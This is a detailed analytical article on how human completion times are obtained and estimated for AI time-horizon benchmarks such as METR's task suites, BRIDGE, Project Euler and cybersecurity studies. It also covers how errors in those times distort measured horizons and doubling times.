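*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR required the contributor to recruit a tester, and that both earned more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner completed the task, so the contributor believes METR based its estimate mainly on those hours. The contributor trusts the tester's honesty but objects to the incentive to report long times. Baseliners, by contrast, earn bonuses for short times.

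### How many lengths are estimates

The 2025 paper had 21 estimated task lengths, all in HCAST. That number has since roughly tripled. The table combines METR's counts with Nguyen and Fithian's 29% figure.

| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| – with an estimated length | 21 (12%) | about 66 (29%) |
| Tasks under 8 hours | 156 | 197 |
| – with an estimated length | 13 (8%) | about 40 (20%) |
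| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| – with an estimated length | 8 (57%) | 26 (84%) |

Long tasks account for only 18 of the roughly 45 additional estimates. All 66 SWAA tasks have timings, so the share of tasks with estimated lengths is higher within HCAST (about 42% in TH1.1) than overall.

Even the five long tasks that METR counts as timed may not have measured lengths. METR doesn't name them, but TH1.1 contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, and METR sets the length of each at eight hours. If these are the same five, METR has no measured length for any HCAST task of eight hours or more. That would be unsurprising, since METR paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task.

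### Why METR rarely times long tasks

Long attempts are expensive, and most of them fail. Suppose one in four attempts at a 16-hour task succeeds and every attempt lasts 16 hours. METR would need about 12 attempts to get three successes, which would take 192 hours and cost $19,200 at $100 an hour. Doing this for 26 such tasks would take about 5,000 hours, twice as long as all the baselines in the 2025 paper combined.

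Staff time is another limit. In a reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone apparently from METR says that the incomplete set of baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years. The writer predicts that as tasks get longer, making and timing them will become exponentially harder and the results will become less valid, partly because most work that takes a person 16 hours or more isn't fully self-contained. The writer thinks METR may be able to tell next year whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

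Another commenter on the post argues that only very good programmers can complete tasks longer than about eight hours, and that fewer people qualify as tasks get longer. If so, baseliners become harder to find, and their times come from an increasingly exceptional group.

New benchmarks with longer tasks can also rely on estimates. In MirrorCode, a benchmark built by METR and Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. Epoch AI estimates that this would take a human engineer weeks.

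### How accurate the estimates are

METR has tested its estimates against successful baselines it obtained later for the same tasks. It found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the task's length, compared with a factor of about three for individual baselines. On a natural-log scale, METR puts the standard deviation of the errors at 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for individual baselines. A task estimated at 16 hours would therefore have an 80% range of about 4 to 61 hours.

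The value of a measurement is inversely proportional to the variance of its error, so an estimate is worth 0.78²/1.05², or about 0.55, of a successful baseline. If a task has one successful baseline and an independent estimate, averaging their logarithms with about a third of the weight on the estimate would reduce the standard deviation of the error from 0.78 to 0.63. METR's published method uses only the baseline in such cases.

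The test covers only tasks that a baseliner completed, while METR uses estimates mainly for tasks that baseliners failed or never attempted. Estimates for those tasks could easily be worse. But some of the measured error may come from the baselines themselves. If METR treated the average of two successful times as exact, the error of the estimates alone would be about 0.89 instead of 1.05.

METR also models the errors as having no consistent direction, and it doesn't report whether the estimates were too long or too short on average. Paying testers more for longer reported times could make the estimates too long.

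Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three of the baseline times. That would imply a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is worse than METR's 1.05, where about 70% should be that close. Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's March note to Barry, so the 1.05 appears to be Barry's own measurement and deserves more weight than a figure Barry heard from someone else. Barry was also surprised that critics of time horizons say so little about estimated tasks, since the problem will grow as tasks get longer.

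The HCAST contributor found that METR's data listed the easy version of their own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours. If the hard version takes at least as long as the easy one, we can tell without timing either that at least one estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.3 or more.

Errors like this are probably common. If errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.05, two tasks of equal length would get estimates at least this far apart, in this direction, about 35% of the time. Even if the hard version took twice as long, the chance would be about 19%. METR could avoid some of these reversals by comparing estimates within each task family before using them.

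METR's public data marks each task length as a baseline or an estimate, so other researchers can leave the estimates out. When the contributor left them out of the 2025 data, the overall trend hardly changed.

### How BRIDGE predicts human times

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) instead infers human times from AI models' results. It estimates how difficult each task is for models, then converts that difficulty into hours.

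Liu and colleagues start with a table of which models succeeded at which tasks. It covers METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity competition problems), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) and GDPval (professional tasks from 44 occupations). When METR ran a model several times on a task, the table records a success if at least half of the runs succeeded. About half of the table is empty because nobody has run every model on every task.

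They then fit an item-response model with this formula:

p(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the logistic function from the time horizon formula. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. The fitting procedure adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and values of a together to match the table as closely as possible.

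At this stage, difficulty has no everyday unit. Liu and colleagues supply one by fitting a straight line to METR's tasks, whose human times (h) are already known:

log h = intercept + slope × b

Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so if the line gives an estimate of one hour for a task, it gives about 5.1 hours for a task two units harder. The same line converts a model's ability into a 50% time horizon, because a model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

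The line's predictions can be far off despite its R² of 0.81, because R² measures error relative to the spread of task lengths, and METR's tasks range from 1 second to 30 hours. If the lengths were spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, the prediction errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 natural log units. Only 80% of predictions would then be within a factor of 6.5, which is worse than METR's researchers did by judgement. Some of that error would come from noise in METR's own times.

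The long end of the line also depends on estimates. TH1.0 has 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR estimated the lengths of eight of these tasks and probably set most or all of the others at eight hours. BRIDGE therefore isn't an independent check on METR's longest task lengths.

### How well the predictions hold up

Liu and colleagues tested the conversion on two benchmarks with some information about human times. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with each step up in the annotators' time labels. The predictions also matched those labels better than predictions based only on the share of models that solved each task, and better than estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from a description.

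Cybench provides actual completion times, and 92.3% of BRIDGE's predictions were within a factor of two of them. By comparison, with METR's standard deviation of 0.78, only about 63% of single baselines would be that close to a task's true length. The language models ranked the problems in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

However, the R² on Cybench was only 0.45. Predictions this close should have explained most of the variation if the problems had covered a wide range of times, so either the range was narrow or the few large misses were very large. Liu and colleagues also left out every problem that no model had solved, because the results can't show how difficult such a problem is. This seriously limits the method as a substitute for timing, because people most need a substitute for long tasks, which models often can't yet solve.

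METR aims to measure the typical time a skilled outsider takes to complete a task. SWE-bench Verified's labels are estimates of how long engineers who know the codebase would take, and Cybench records how long the first solver took in a competition. Both should usually be shorter than METR's times, so a method calibrated on METR's times could match both benchmarks only by predicting shorter times than METR would measure.

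BRIDGE's straight line may also be wrong for short tasks. If difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 human minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found, BRIDGE can't reliably distinguish a 2-minute task from a 30-minute one. At best, it could predict about 8 minutes for both and be wrong by a factor of almost four each time. Its predictions for SWE-bench Verified and GDPval are most often between 4 and 15 minutes, well within the 2-to-30-minute range. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than the current ones may not follow a straight line.

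Only six models in the list in Liu and colleagues' appendix have results on both METR's tasks and another benchmark, so the link between benchmarks is also weak. Of those six, only GPT-4o has results on Cybench, and none has results on GDPval or MLE-bench. If the six models ran with a weaker agent set-up on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, the SWE-bench Verified issues would look too difficult and their predicted times would be too long. Liu and colleagues show that the difficulty estimates barely change when they delete half of the results at random, but random deletion doesn't test for this kind of shared error.

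### The circularity objection

METR found that models fail more often on longer tasks, and this is a discovery about models because METR's method bases difficulty on people. BRIDGE infers difficulty from models' results, so it necessarily assigns long times to the tasks that models fail.

Suppose a set of spreadsheet tasks takes people one hour each, but the tasks are as hard for models as ten-hour software tasks. Timing people would show that a model with a ten-hour horizon on software has only a one-hour horizon on spreadsheets. BRIDGE would predict that the spreadsheet tasks take people ten hours, so its results would not show that the model is weaker on spreadsheets.

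The error could be large, because METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. For example, METR changed a paper-search task in a way that made it slower for people but easier for o1. From o1's results alone, BRIDGE would estimate a shorter time for the version that takes people longer.

The way evaluators score a task can also change its predicted human time. For GDPval, Gemini 3 Pro graded the models' work without seeing an expert's version. A more lenient grader would pass more of the work, which would lower the predicted human times even though the tasks were the same.

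Leaving the model under evaluation out of the calculation would remove the most direct circularity, but the result would still reflect weaknesses that most models share. Models tend to succeed at the same tasks: Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' successes, though this is partly because all models do worse on long tasks.

BRIDGE's horizons double about every six months, which is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues present it as independent. They argue for a straight line between ability and the logarithm of human time by starting from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The line fits METR's tasks fairly well even without that argument, but its slope comes from METR's human times. BRIDGE adds evidence that ability has risen steadily across a wider set of benchmarks, by about 0.85 units every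 six months, but converting that rise into a doubling of human time depends on METR's data.

Nguyen and Fithian found something similar. When they rescaled the models' ability scores without using their fitted relationship between difficulty and human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. They consider such scores useful but argue that the scores shouldn't be called time horizons if that relationship isn't a straight line.

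BRIDGE's results for the newest models also differ from METR's. BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first and gives the best model a horizon of roughly two hours. In TH1.1, METR measured 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The difference is too large to treat the two methods as interchangeable, though it doesn't show which number is better.

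### What could replace a timing

A reasonable minimum standard is that any substitute for timing should be as accurate as one successful baseline, with 80% of its values within a factor of about three of the correct time. Its values also shouldn't be much too high or too low on average, because combining many tasks won't remove that error.

METR would need to test researchers' estimates on long tasks, where it relies on them most. It could choose some of the 26 tasks at random, extend the eight-hour limit and pay people to attempt each one until someone finishes. If the errors are as large as METR reports, one success on each of 14 tasks would be enough to measure the average error to within a factor of two. If the tasks take 16 hours and one attempt in four succeeds, this would cost about $90,000 before bonuses. That is expensive for 14 measurements, but they would also help show how far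 to trust the estimates METR couldn't afford to check.

QA times may take less work to test. If METR kept the times its QA testers took to check that each task was possible, it could compare them with baseline times on the same tasks and learn whether the testers are usually faster or slower. It could easily correct for a consistent difference, but if the difference varied widely from task to task, QA times would be little better than guesses.

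Language models that estimate times from task descriptions would need testing on private tasks with unpublished timings, because they could have learned published ones in training. The reply apparently from METR lists calibrating such AI judges as active research. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 overestimated Cybench times and failed to separate the longer SWE-bench Verified issues from the shorter ones. Calibration could correct the overestimates fairly easily, but the second problem means the estimates lack information about which issues take longer.

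BRIDGE would need a harder test, with METR-style timings of tasks from a field outside its calibration data, including some longer than any it has used. Liu and colleagues would have to predict the human times before seeing them and without using results from the models they want to measure. The most informative tasks would be ones that people finish quickly but models usually fail. If BRIDGE predicted long human times for these tasks, it would still be a useful scale of difficulty for AI, but its estimates would not represent how long people take.

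## How other studies have timed people

Several groups have calculated time horizons without a timing programme as large as METR's. They take their human times from exam rules, competition records, demonstrations, estimates and their own timed attempts.

Different rules can give quite different lengths for the same task. Suppose again that two people finish a task in 2 and 3 hours, and two others give up after 4 and 8 hours. METR's usual rule gives a length of 2.4 hours, counting only the fastest solver gives 2 hours, and a rule METR adopted for other benchmarks in July 2025 gives 4.9 hours.

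### METR's second definition

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR estimated horizons on existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, computer use and driving. Its original definition ignores how many people fail, and METR now wanted tasks that fewer people solve to count as longer. Where it had human success rates, it therefore divided the human time by the success rate:

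task length = t/q

Here t is the time an attempt takes and q is the share of people who succeed. METR interprets the result as the total time people would be expected to spend if they attempted the task one after another until someone succeeded. To see why, call that total E. The first person spends t, and with probability 1 − q they fail and the process starts again:

E = t + (1 − q)E

Solving for E gives t/q. The argument assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. In the example, half of the people succeed, so the formula doubles the geometric mean of 2.45 hours to 4.9 hours. This is less than the 8.5 hours worked per success, because the people who failed worked longer than those who succeeded.

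The table shows where METR got its human times.

| Benchmark | Source of human times | Adjusted for human failures? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Timed attempts, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the codebase | No |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | Lengths of demonstrations | Yes |
| WebArena (using websites) | Records of people doing the tasks | No |
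| Mock AIME (a maths exam) | The exam's time limit, divided among the questions | Yes |
| MATH (maths competition problems) | Thomas Kwa's own attempts, 24 of 28 correct | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | Kwa's typical times when practising for interviews | No |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' times | No |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | No |
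| Tesla's self-driving software | Distance driven, at assumed speeds | No |
| RLBench (robot tasks) | Lengths of demonstrations | No |

On OSWorld, people succeeded 72.36% of the time overall, so METR multiplied every task's time by 1.38. The adjustment was much larger on Mock AIME. The exam gives people three hours for 15 questions, and METR assumed that the last question takes five times as long as the first, which gives about 5 minutes for the first and 24 for the last. METR then estimated that a strong student who gets about ten questions right would have a 98% chance of answering the first question correctly and a 10% chance on the last.

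Dividing by those rates gives the last question a length of about four hours, longer than the whole exam. This length makes some sense as a measure of difficulty, but it no longer describes how long anyone works on the question. It also depends heavily on the choice of student. METR acknowledges that the lengths would be shorter for top scorers, and says it chose this level of student to be roughly consistent with its baseliners.

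METR didn't adjust the lengths of its own tasks, for the same reason it ignored failures in the 2025 paper. It warns that this may make its software horizons too short compared with those in other domains. Dividing the lengths by the baseliners' overall success rate, which was 51% or 62% depending on how it is counted, would increase them by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

This inconsistency doesn't weaken METR's main comparison, which found horizons for computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, because adjusting the software tasks would widen the gap. The demonstrations may be a bigger problem, since someone who already knows the steps can work much faster than someone attempting the task for the first time, but this is unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference.

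Some substitutes for human time, such as video length, worked poorly. A person can skip through a video to answer a question, so the video's length is a weak indicator of how long the answer takes. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR concluded that the relationship between video length and accuracy was too weak to give a time horizon.

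Kwa assumed that LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard problems take people about 8, 20 and 40 minutes, but models' success fell much more steeply across those groups than it does as METR's tasks get longer. For the slopes to match, hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as easy ones, which METR considers unlikely. The hard problems are probably harder for reasons besides their length.

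### Averaging correct attempts in *Think Fast*

*Think Fast* (2026) counts only correct attempts, as METR originally did, but uses a different average. An item's length is the arithmetic mean of the active time people spent on those attempts. The participants came from professional networks and made 733 attempts, of which 495 were correct.

The choice of average makes only a moderate difference. If these participants' times varied as much as METR's baseliners' did, arithmetic means would be at most about 36% longer than geometric means. Dividing the lengths by the overall success rate of 68%, as in METR's second definition, would make them almost 50% longer.

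The timings also served as examples for estimating the remaining items. This extends a small set of measurements with little extra work, but the estimates aren't independent of one another. If the participants were unusually fast, the other estimates would be too low as well.

### Public solve times on Project Euler

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by programming. It records how long after a problem's publication each registered user first submits the correct answer. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used these public records to estimate how long 50 problems take people, so they didn't have to hire anyone to solve them.

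The clock starts when a problem is published, even for someone who opens it three days later, and it keeps running while people sleep. Holmes and Schmitt take the geometric mean of the five fastest times because those solvers probably started almost immediately. They chose five as a compromise, since a single time is very noisy and counting many more than ten would include people who started hours or days late.

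However, these five are the fastest of an unknown number of volunteers, so a problem that attracts more people would look shorter than an equally hard one that attracts fewer. If everyone started at once and their times varied as much as METR's baseliners' did, the five fastest of 100 people would take about a fifth of the median time, and the five fastest of 1,000 would take about a tenth.

People who try a problem and never solve it have no recorded time, so nobody can calculate a human success rate. Solvers can also keep guessing until the site accepts an answer, while most of the models could submit only one answer per attempt. Holmes and Schmitt add that some of the fastest solvers may have used AI, especially on recent problems.

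They recalculated the 50% horizons of three models with different numbers of solvers:

| Fastest solvers counted | Typical problem length | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 min | 2.7 h | 2.7 h | 1.7 h |
| 5 | 26 min | 4.3 h | 3.4 h | 2.6 h |
| 20 | 1.1 h | 17.9 h | 8.4 h | 9.2 h |
| 50 | 3.3 h | 107 h | 37.5 h | 44.9 h |

From the first row to the last, the typical problem gets about 12 times longer, but GPT-5.4's horizon gets 40 times longer, and Gemini moves ahead of Claude. Counting more solvers therefore lengthens some problems by a larger factor than others. A few hard problems largely determine the horizons, because only three or four of the 50 problems in the five-solver version are longer than any of these models' horizons.

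Holmes and Schmitt argue that their horizons are lower bounds on what METR's method would give with a fixed panel of strong solvers. This holds only if at least five qualified people started each problem soon after it was published and worked without a break. That is plausible for a popular site, but the records don't show whether it happened.

### Cybersecurity: measured or estimated?

Cybersecurity researchers have a similar source of free data in capture-the-flag competitions, where teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Peters (2025) combined 552 tasks from five sets in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. Only the 40 tasks from Cybench had recorded competition times, and Peters mostly used the time of the first team to solve each one.

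Nearly all the other times were estimates. For three of the sets, Peters estimated some times by hand or took them from Cybench, asked Claude 4 Opus to estimate others, reviewed the answers and repeated the process. Peters is a software engineer, not a security specialist, and relied more on AI as the tasks got longer and more complex.

The best models had a horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time. Peters suspects that a large part of the gap comes from using elite teams' times, and a rough calculation supports this. If competitors' times varied as much as those of METR's baseliners, the fastest of 100 competitors would finish in about a seventh of the median time. The Cybench times also guided estimates for the other competition problems, so those estimates could have the same bias.

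But Peters also gives reasons why the tasks may really be harder for models. One wrong step can make an attack fail with little sign of what went wrong, whereas a programmer usually gets more chances to find and correct a mistake.

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) estimated a horizon of about one hour, using a competition with 62 challenges and over 8,000 registered teams. They timed each team from when it first opened a challenge to when it submitted the flag. This is better than starting the clock when the challenge was published, but it still includes breaks and time spent on other challenges. The average team had more than two registered players, so an hour on the clock could represent more than one person-hour of work.

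Petrov and Volkov describe the result as an hour of effort for a median participant, but their main chart uses the times of the top 1% of teams. They tried several definitions of an expert team and report that the horizon stayed within a similar order of magnitude, which still allows severalfold differences. The two studies also used different models and agent software, so the tenfold gap between them can't be attributed to the human times alone.

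Peters then set out to replace the AI-assisted estimates. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) describes a plan to pay a security expert for time estimates and compare them with first-solve times where those existed. Peters reports in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to a non-profit, Lyptus Research. In a recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus also offered to pay professionals for real-world time data on tasks matched to their skills.

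The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that ten security professionals took part in a study of 291 tasks. Each would have had to attempt about 29 tasks to time every task once, so many of the human times are probably estimates. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of roughly three hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also combined measured and estimated times, according to its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI says the estimates could be too high or too low, and that it has only a few human baselines for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. It doesn't explain in the post how it treats failed attempts or averages the times.

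AISI also uses human time to measure partial progress through simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 14 hours. The best run that AISI reported in its comparison of seven models completed 22 steps, over two thirds of the total, but those steps account for less than half of the estimated time, about 6 hours.

### What researchers should report

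*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, requires evaluators to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Evaluators should also give the human results, the resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. They should justify any summary measure of the human results that is neither a mean nor the measure used for the AI results. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and describe how they obtained any expert judgements used instead.

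By these standards, Holmes and Schmitt do well at explaining their average and how the human and AI tests differed. They can't report the solvers' qualifications or tools, because the site didn't control either. AISI doesn't say how many experts it timed or how it found them. Peters is open about how the estimates were made, which meets the standard for cases where nobody has timed people.

The list is less complete for studies of completion time, which should also report when the clock starts and stops, whether breaks count, how many people started, and when and why the unsuccessful ones stopped. Publishing every individual time, including those from failed attempts, would be most useful because readers could then calculate a task's length under whichever definition they preferred.

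### Why the horizons aren't comparable

The table compares the main conventions.

| Study | Whose time | Clock | Human failures | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST tasks | Paid professionals with little context | Working time without breaks | Left out | Geometric mean |
| METR, other domains | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark | Divides by success rate on three benchmarks | Depends on the benchmark |
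| *Think Fast* | People from professional networks | Active time | Left out | Arithmetic mean |
| Holmes and Schmitt | Five fastest volunteers | From publication to correct answer | Not recorded | Geometric mean |
| Petrov and Volkov | Competition teams, top 1% in main chart | From first access to correct flag | No completion time | Typical team's time |
| Peters | First team to solve, or estimates | Competition time | No completion time | One time or one estimate |
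| AISI | Security experts, or their estimates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The difference between arithmetic and geometric means is small and fairly easy to correct. Correcting for how studies treat failures is harder because it requires knowing how many people tried, which public solve times don't include. The choice of people matters most. There is no general way to convert the fastest competition team's time into a typical contractor's time without knowing how many teams tried and how much their times varied.

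Even with perfect human times, the horizons wouldn't be fully comparable, because the studies use different tasks and test models under different conditions. AISI reports 80% horizons, which are usually several times shorter than 50% horizons. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

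Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, 3.4 hours on Project Euler and roughly three hours on Lyptus's cyber tasks. Whether the model looks better at software or mathematics depends on how many of the fastest human solvers are counted on Project Euler. Holmes and Schmitt counted five, which makes it look much better at software. If they had counted 50, its Project Euler horizon would have been 37.5 hours, and it would have looked better at mathematics.

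## How errors in human times change time horizons and trends

The effect of errors in human times on the trend depends on their pattern. Multiplying every time by the same factor changes every horizon but not how fast horizons grow. For example, counting only the fastest solvers gives shorter task lengths than timing ordinary contractors, but both methods could give the same doubling time. Random errors make the relationship between task length and success less clear, and an error factor that grows with task length changes the growth rate.

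### The same error on every task

If every human time is off by the same factor, every time horizon is off by that factor too. On a logarithmic chart, this shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

Kwa and colleagues calculate that a uniform error in time horizons changes forecasts little compared with an error in the doubling time. They start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If every true horizon were half as long as measured, models would need one more doubling, adding 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long as estimated, the same eight doublings would take an extra 4.8 years.

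In January 2026, METR described consistency as the most important thing about its conventions for baseline times, but a rule applied consistently can still produce different errors on different tasks. For example, METR leaves failed attempts out of all its task lengths, which lowers the estimates most for long tasks because people fail them more often.

### Errors that grow with task length

Suppose human times are correct for one-minute tasks but only half of what they should be for eight-hour tasks, and the error grows evenly on a logarithmic scale in between. With times in minutes, the relationship is:

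recorded time = (true time)^b

The recorded time is correct at one minute for any b, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Eight hours is 480 minutes, which has to come out as 240, so:

b = log 240 / log 480 ≈ 0.888

| True length | Recorded length | Recorded as a share of true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 38 minutes | 63% |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 50% |
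| 167 hours | 59 hours | 36% |

A time horizon is a point on the same scale, so its logarithm also shrinks to 0.888 of the true value. Measured horizons therefore grow more slowly than true ones:

measured doubling time = true doubling time / b

A true doubling time of 178 days would be measured as about 200 days, and forecasts would be too late. o1's measured time horizon of 39 minutes would really be 62 minutes. At the true rate, a model would reach a one-month horizon 3.6 years after o1, rather than the 4.4 years forecast from the recorded numbers.

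METR argues that errors of this kind wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much, because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. The formula supports this, since an error that grows from nothing to a factor of two across that range makes the measured doubling time 8% too long if the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and 7% too short if they are too long. Even a tenfold error would make it only 33% too long or 20% too short.

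The wide range helps much less when studying a short stretch of the trend. In the earlier model where everyone stops after eight hours, recorded lengths rise only 3.8-fold, from 57 minutes to 3.6 hours, as true lengths rise eightfold, from one hour to eight. Over that stretch, a true doubling time of four months would look like slightly more than six.

SWE-bench Verified is a real example of an error in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days there, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that annotators underestimated how long the easiest issues take, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

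Their own timings show that errors in human times could explain the whole difference between the two trends. Baseliners typically took 32.9 minutes on issues recorded as 3.9 minutes, and 131.6 minutes on issues recorded as 120. The recorded times rise 31-fold while the measured times rise fourfold, which gives a b of about 2.5. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time from 70 days to about 173. The correction is very rough because it relies on timings for only six issues, and it overshoots METR's 143 days.

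### Two kinds of random error

A task whose true length is two hours might be recorded as taking three because its baseliners happened to be slow. Statisticians call this *classical error*, meaning that measured values scatter around the true one. The longest recorded lengths tend to be too long and the shortest too short, so the errors don't simply average out when someone fits a curve.

Let μ be the average log length in a task suite, τ the standard deviation of the true log lengths, and s the standard deviation of the errors. If both follow bell curves, the average true log length of tasks with a recorded log length w is:

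μ + λ(w − μ), where λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

An agent succeeds half the time where this average equals its true log horizon. Solving for w gives:

measured log horizon = μ + (true log horizon − μ)/λ

Since λ is less than 1, noise pushes every horizon away from the middle of the suite. If the middle is 30 minutes and λ is 0.9, a true horizon of eight hours would appear to be 10.9 hours, and a true horizon of two minutes would appear to be 1.5 minutes. The trend would look steeper than it is, and the measured doubling time would be 10% too short. Each model's success rate would also appear to fall less steeply with task length, which usually makes its measured 80% horizon too short.

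The effect on METR's long-run trend should be small. If true lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, τ² would be about 11. METR puts s at 0.78 for a single baseline and 1.05 for an estimate, so λ would be about 0.95 if every length came from a single baseline and 0.91 if every length were an estimate. Even in the second case, the measured doubling time would be about 9% too short.

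In *Berkson error*, by contrast, the true value scatters around the assigned one. METR assigns eight hours to every RE-Bench task, but one might take people five hours and another thirteen. If the true times average eight hours on a logarithmic scale, the error doesn't systematically raise or lower the 50% horizon. It still flattens the curve, because tasks with the same recorded length differ in true length.

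Researchers' estimates could contain either kind of error. A researcher who knows little about a task and gives it the typical length for its type produces Berkson error. One whose guesses are randomly too high or too low, whatever the true length, produces classical error. METR could check which is more common by taking tasks that were estimated and later timed, and plotting the log of the measured time against the log of the estimate. The slope would be about 1 for Berkson error and less than 1 for classical error. In its March note, METR reports the size of the errors but not this slope.

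### The robustness tests in the 2025 paper

In their random-noise test, Kwa and colleagues altered the task lengths 10,000 times and looked at how much the projected date of a one-month horizon moved. METR later reported minimal impact, as the calculation above would predict.

However, this test adds noise to times that are already noisy. It shows that more noise wouldn't change the trend much, but it is weaker evidence of how the trend would look with perfect data.

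The tests that used only the fastest or only the slowest baseline on each task have a different limitation, which is that they mostly multiply every horizon by a constant. On tasks with two successful baselines and a spread of 0.78, the fastest time is typically about 0.64 times the task's true length and the slowest about 1.55 times, whether the task is short or long. The doubling time would change noticeably only if the number of baselines or their spread varied with task length.

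Requiring at least two baselines also removed the tasks that nobody had timed, whose lengths are least certain. Kwa and colleagues give no separate figures for the two tests.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

Alexander Barry, writing for METR in March 2026, tried to estimate what the horizons would be without noise. He used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It works in three steps:

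1. Add noise to the task lengths, refit the curve and record the new horizon. Barry did this 200 times at each of several noise levels.
2. Find the relationship between the amount of added noise and the average change in the horizon.
3. Extend that relationship backwards, from adding noise to removing the amount already there.

If adding one extra dose of noise multiplies the horizon by 1.5, for example, removing the original dose should divide it by about 1.5.

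Barry used the standard deviation of 1.05 for estimated task lengths. For baselined tasks, he reduced the standard deviation of 0.78 according to how many successful baselines each task had. He treated the times for SWAA tasks as exact. The table shows his results for Claude Opus 4.6, whose uncorrected 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes with METR's usual curve.

| Fitted curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
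|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve, with a separate slope for each model | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| The same, with success limited to 99.5% on even the easiest tasks | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Logistic curve with one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull curve | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

A 36% reduction in the time horizon reverses about two thirds of a doubling, or four and a half months of progress at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower the recent end of the trend and leave most of the rest unchanged.

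The strongest models' horizons are the most sensitive to errors in human times because the suite has few tasks longer than those horizons. When noise flattens the curve of a model like Opus 4.6, there are few failures on longer tasks to keep the 50% point from shifting to longer times. Using one slope for all models mostly prevents this, because the slope then also depends on weaker models that fail many tasks. The shared slope also did best when Barry tested each curve on task families left out of the fit, so METR would have good reason to use it even if its human times were perfect.

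Barry is very cautious about the corrections. When he added about as much noise to the data as it already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon increased by between 0% and 150%. He couldn't rule out any correction from zero to a 60% reduction.

Zhao also points out that SIMEX can't distinguish classical from Berkson error, a problem more simulations wouldn't solve. Adding noise changes the result in the same direction in both cases, so if the original error was Berkson, SIMEX corrects for a bias that didn't exist. Nearly all of METR's task lengths of eight hours or more are estimates or fixed values, which are the most likely to have Berkson error. Some of the 36% reduction could therefore be an overcorrection.

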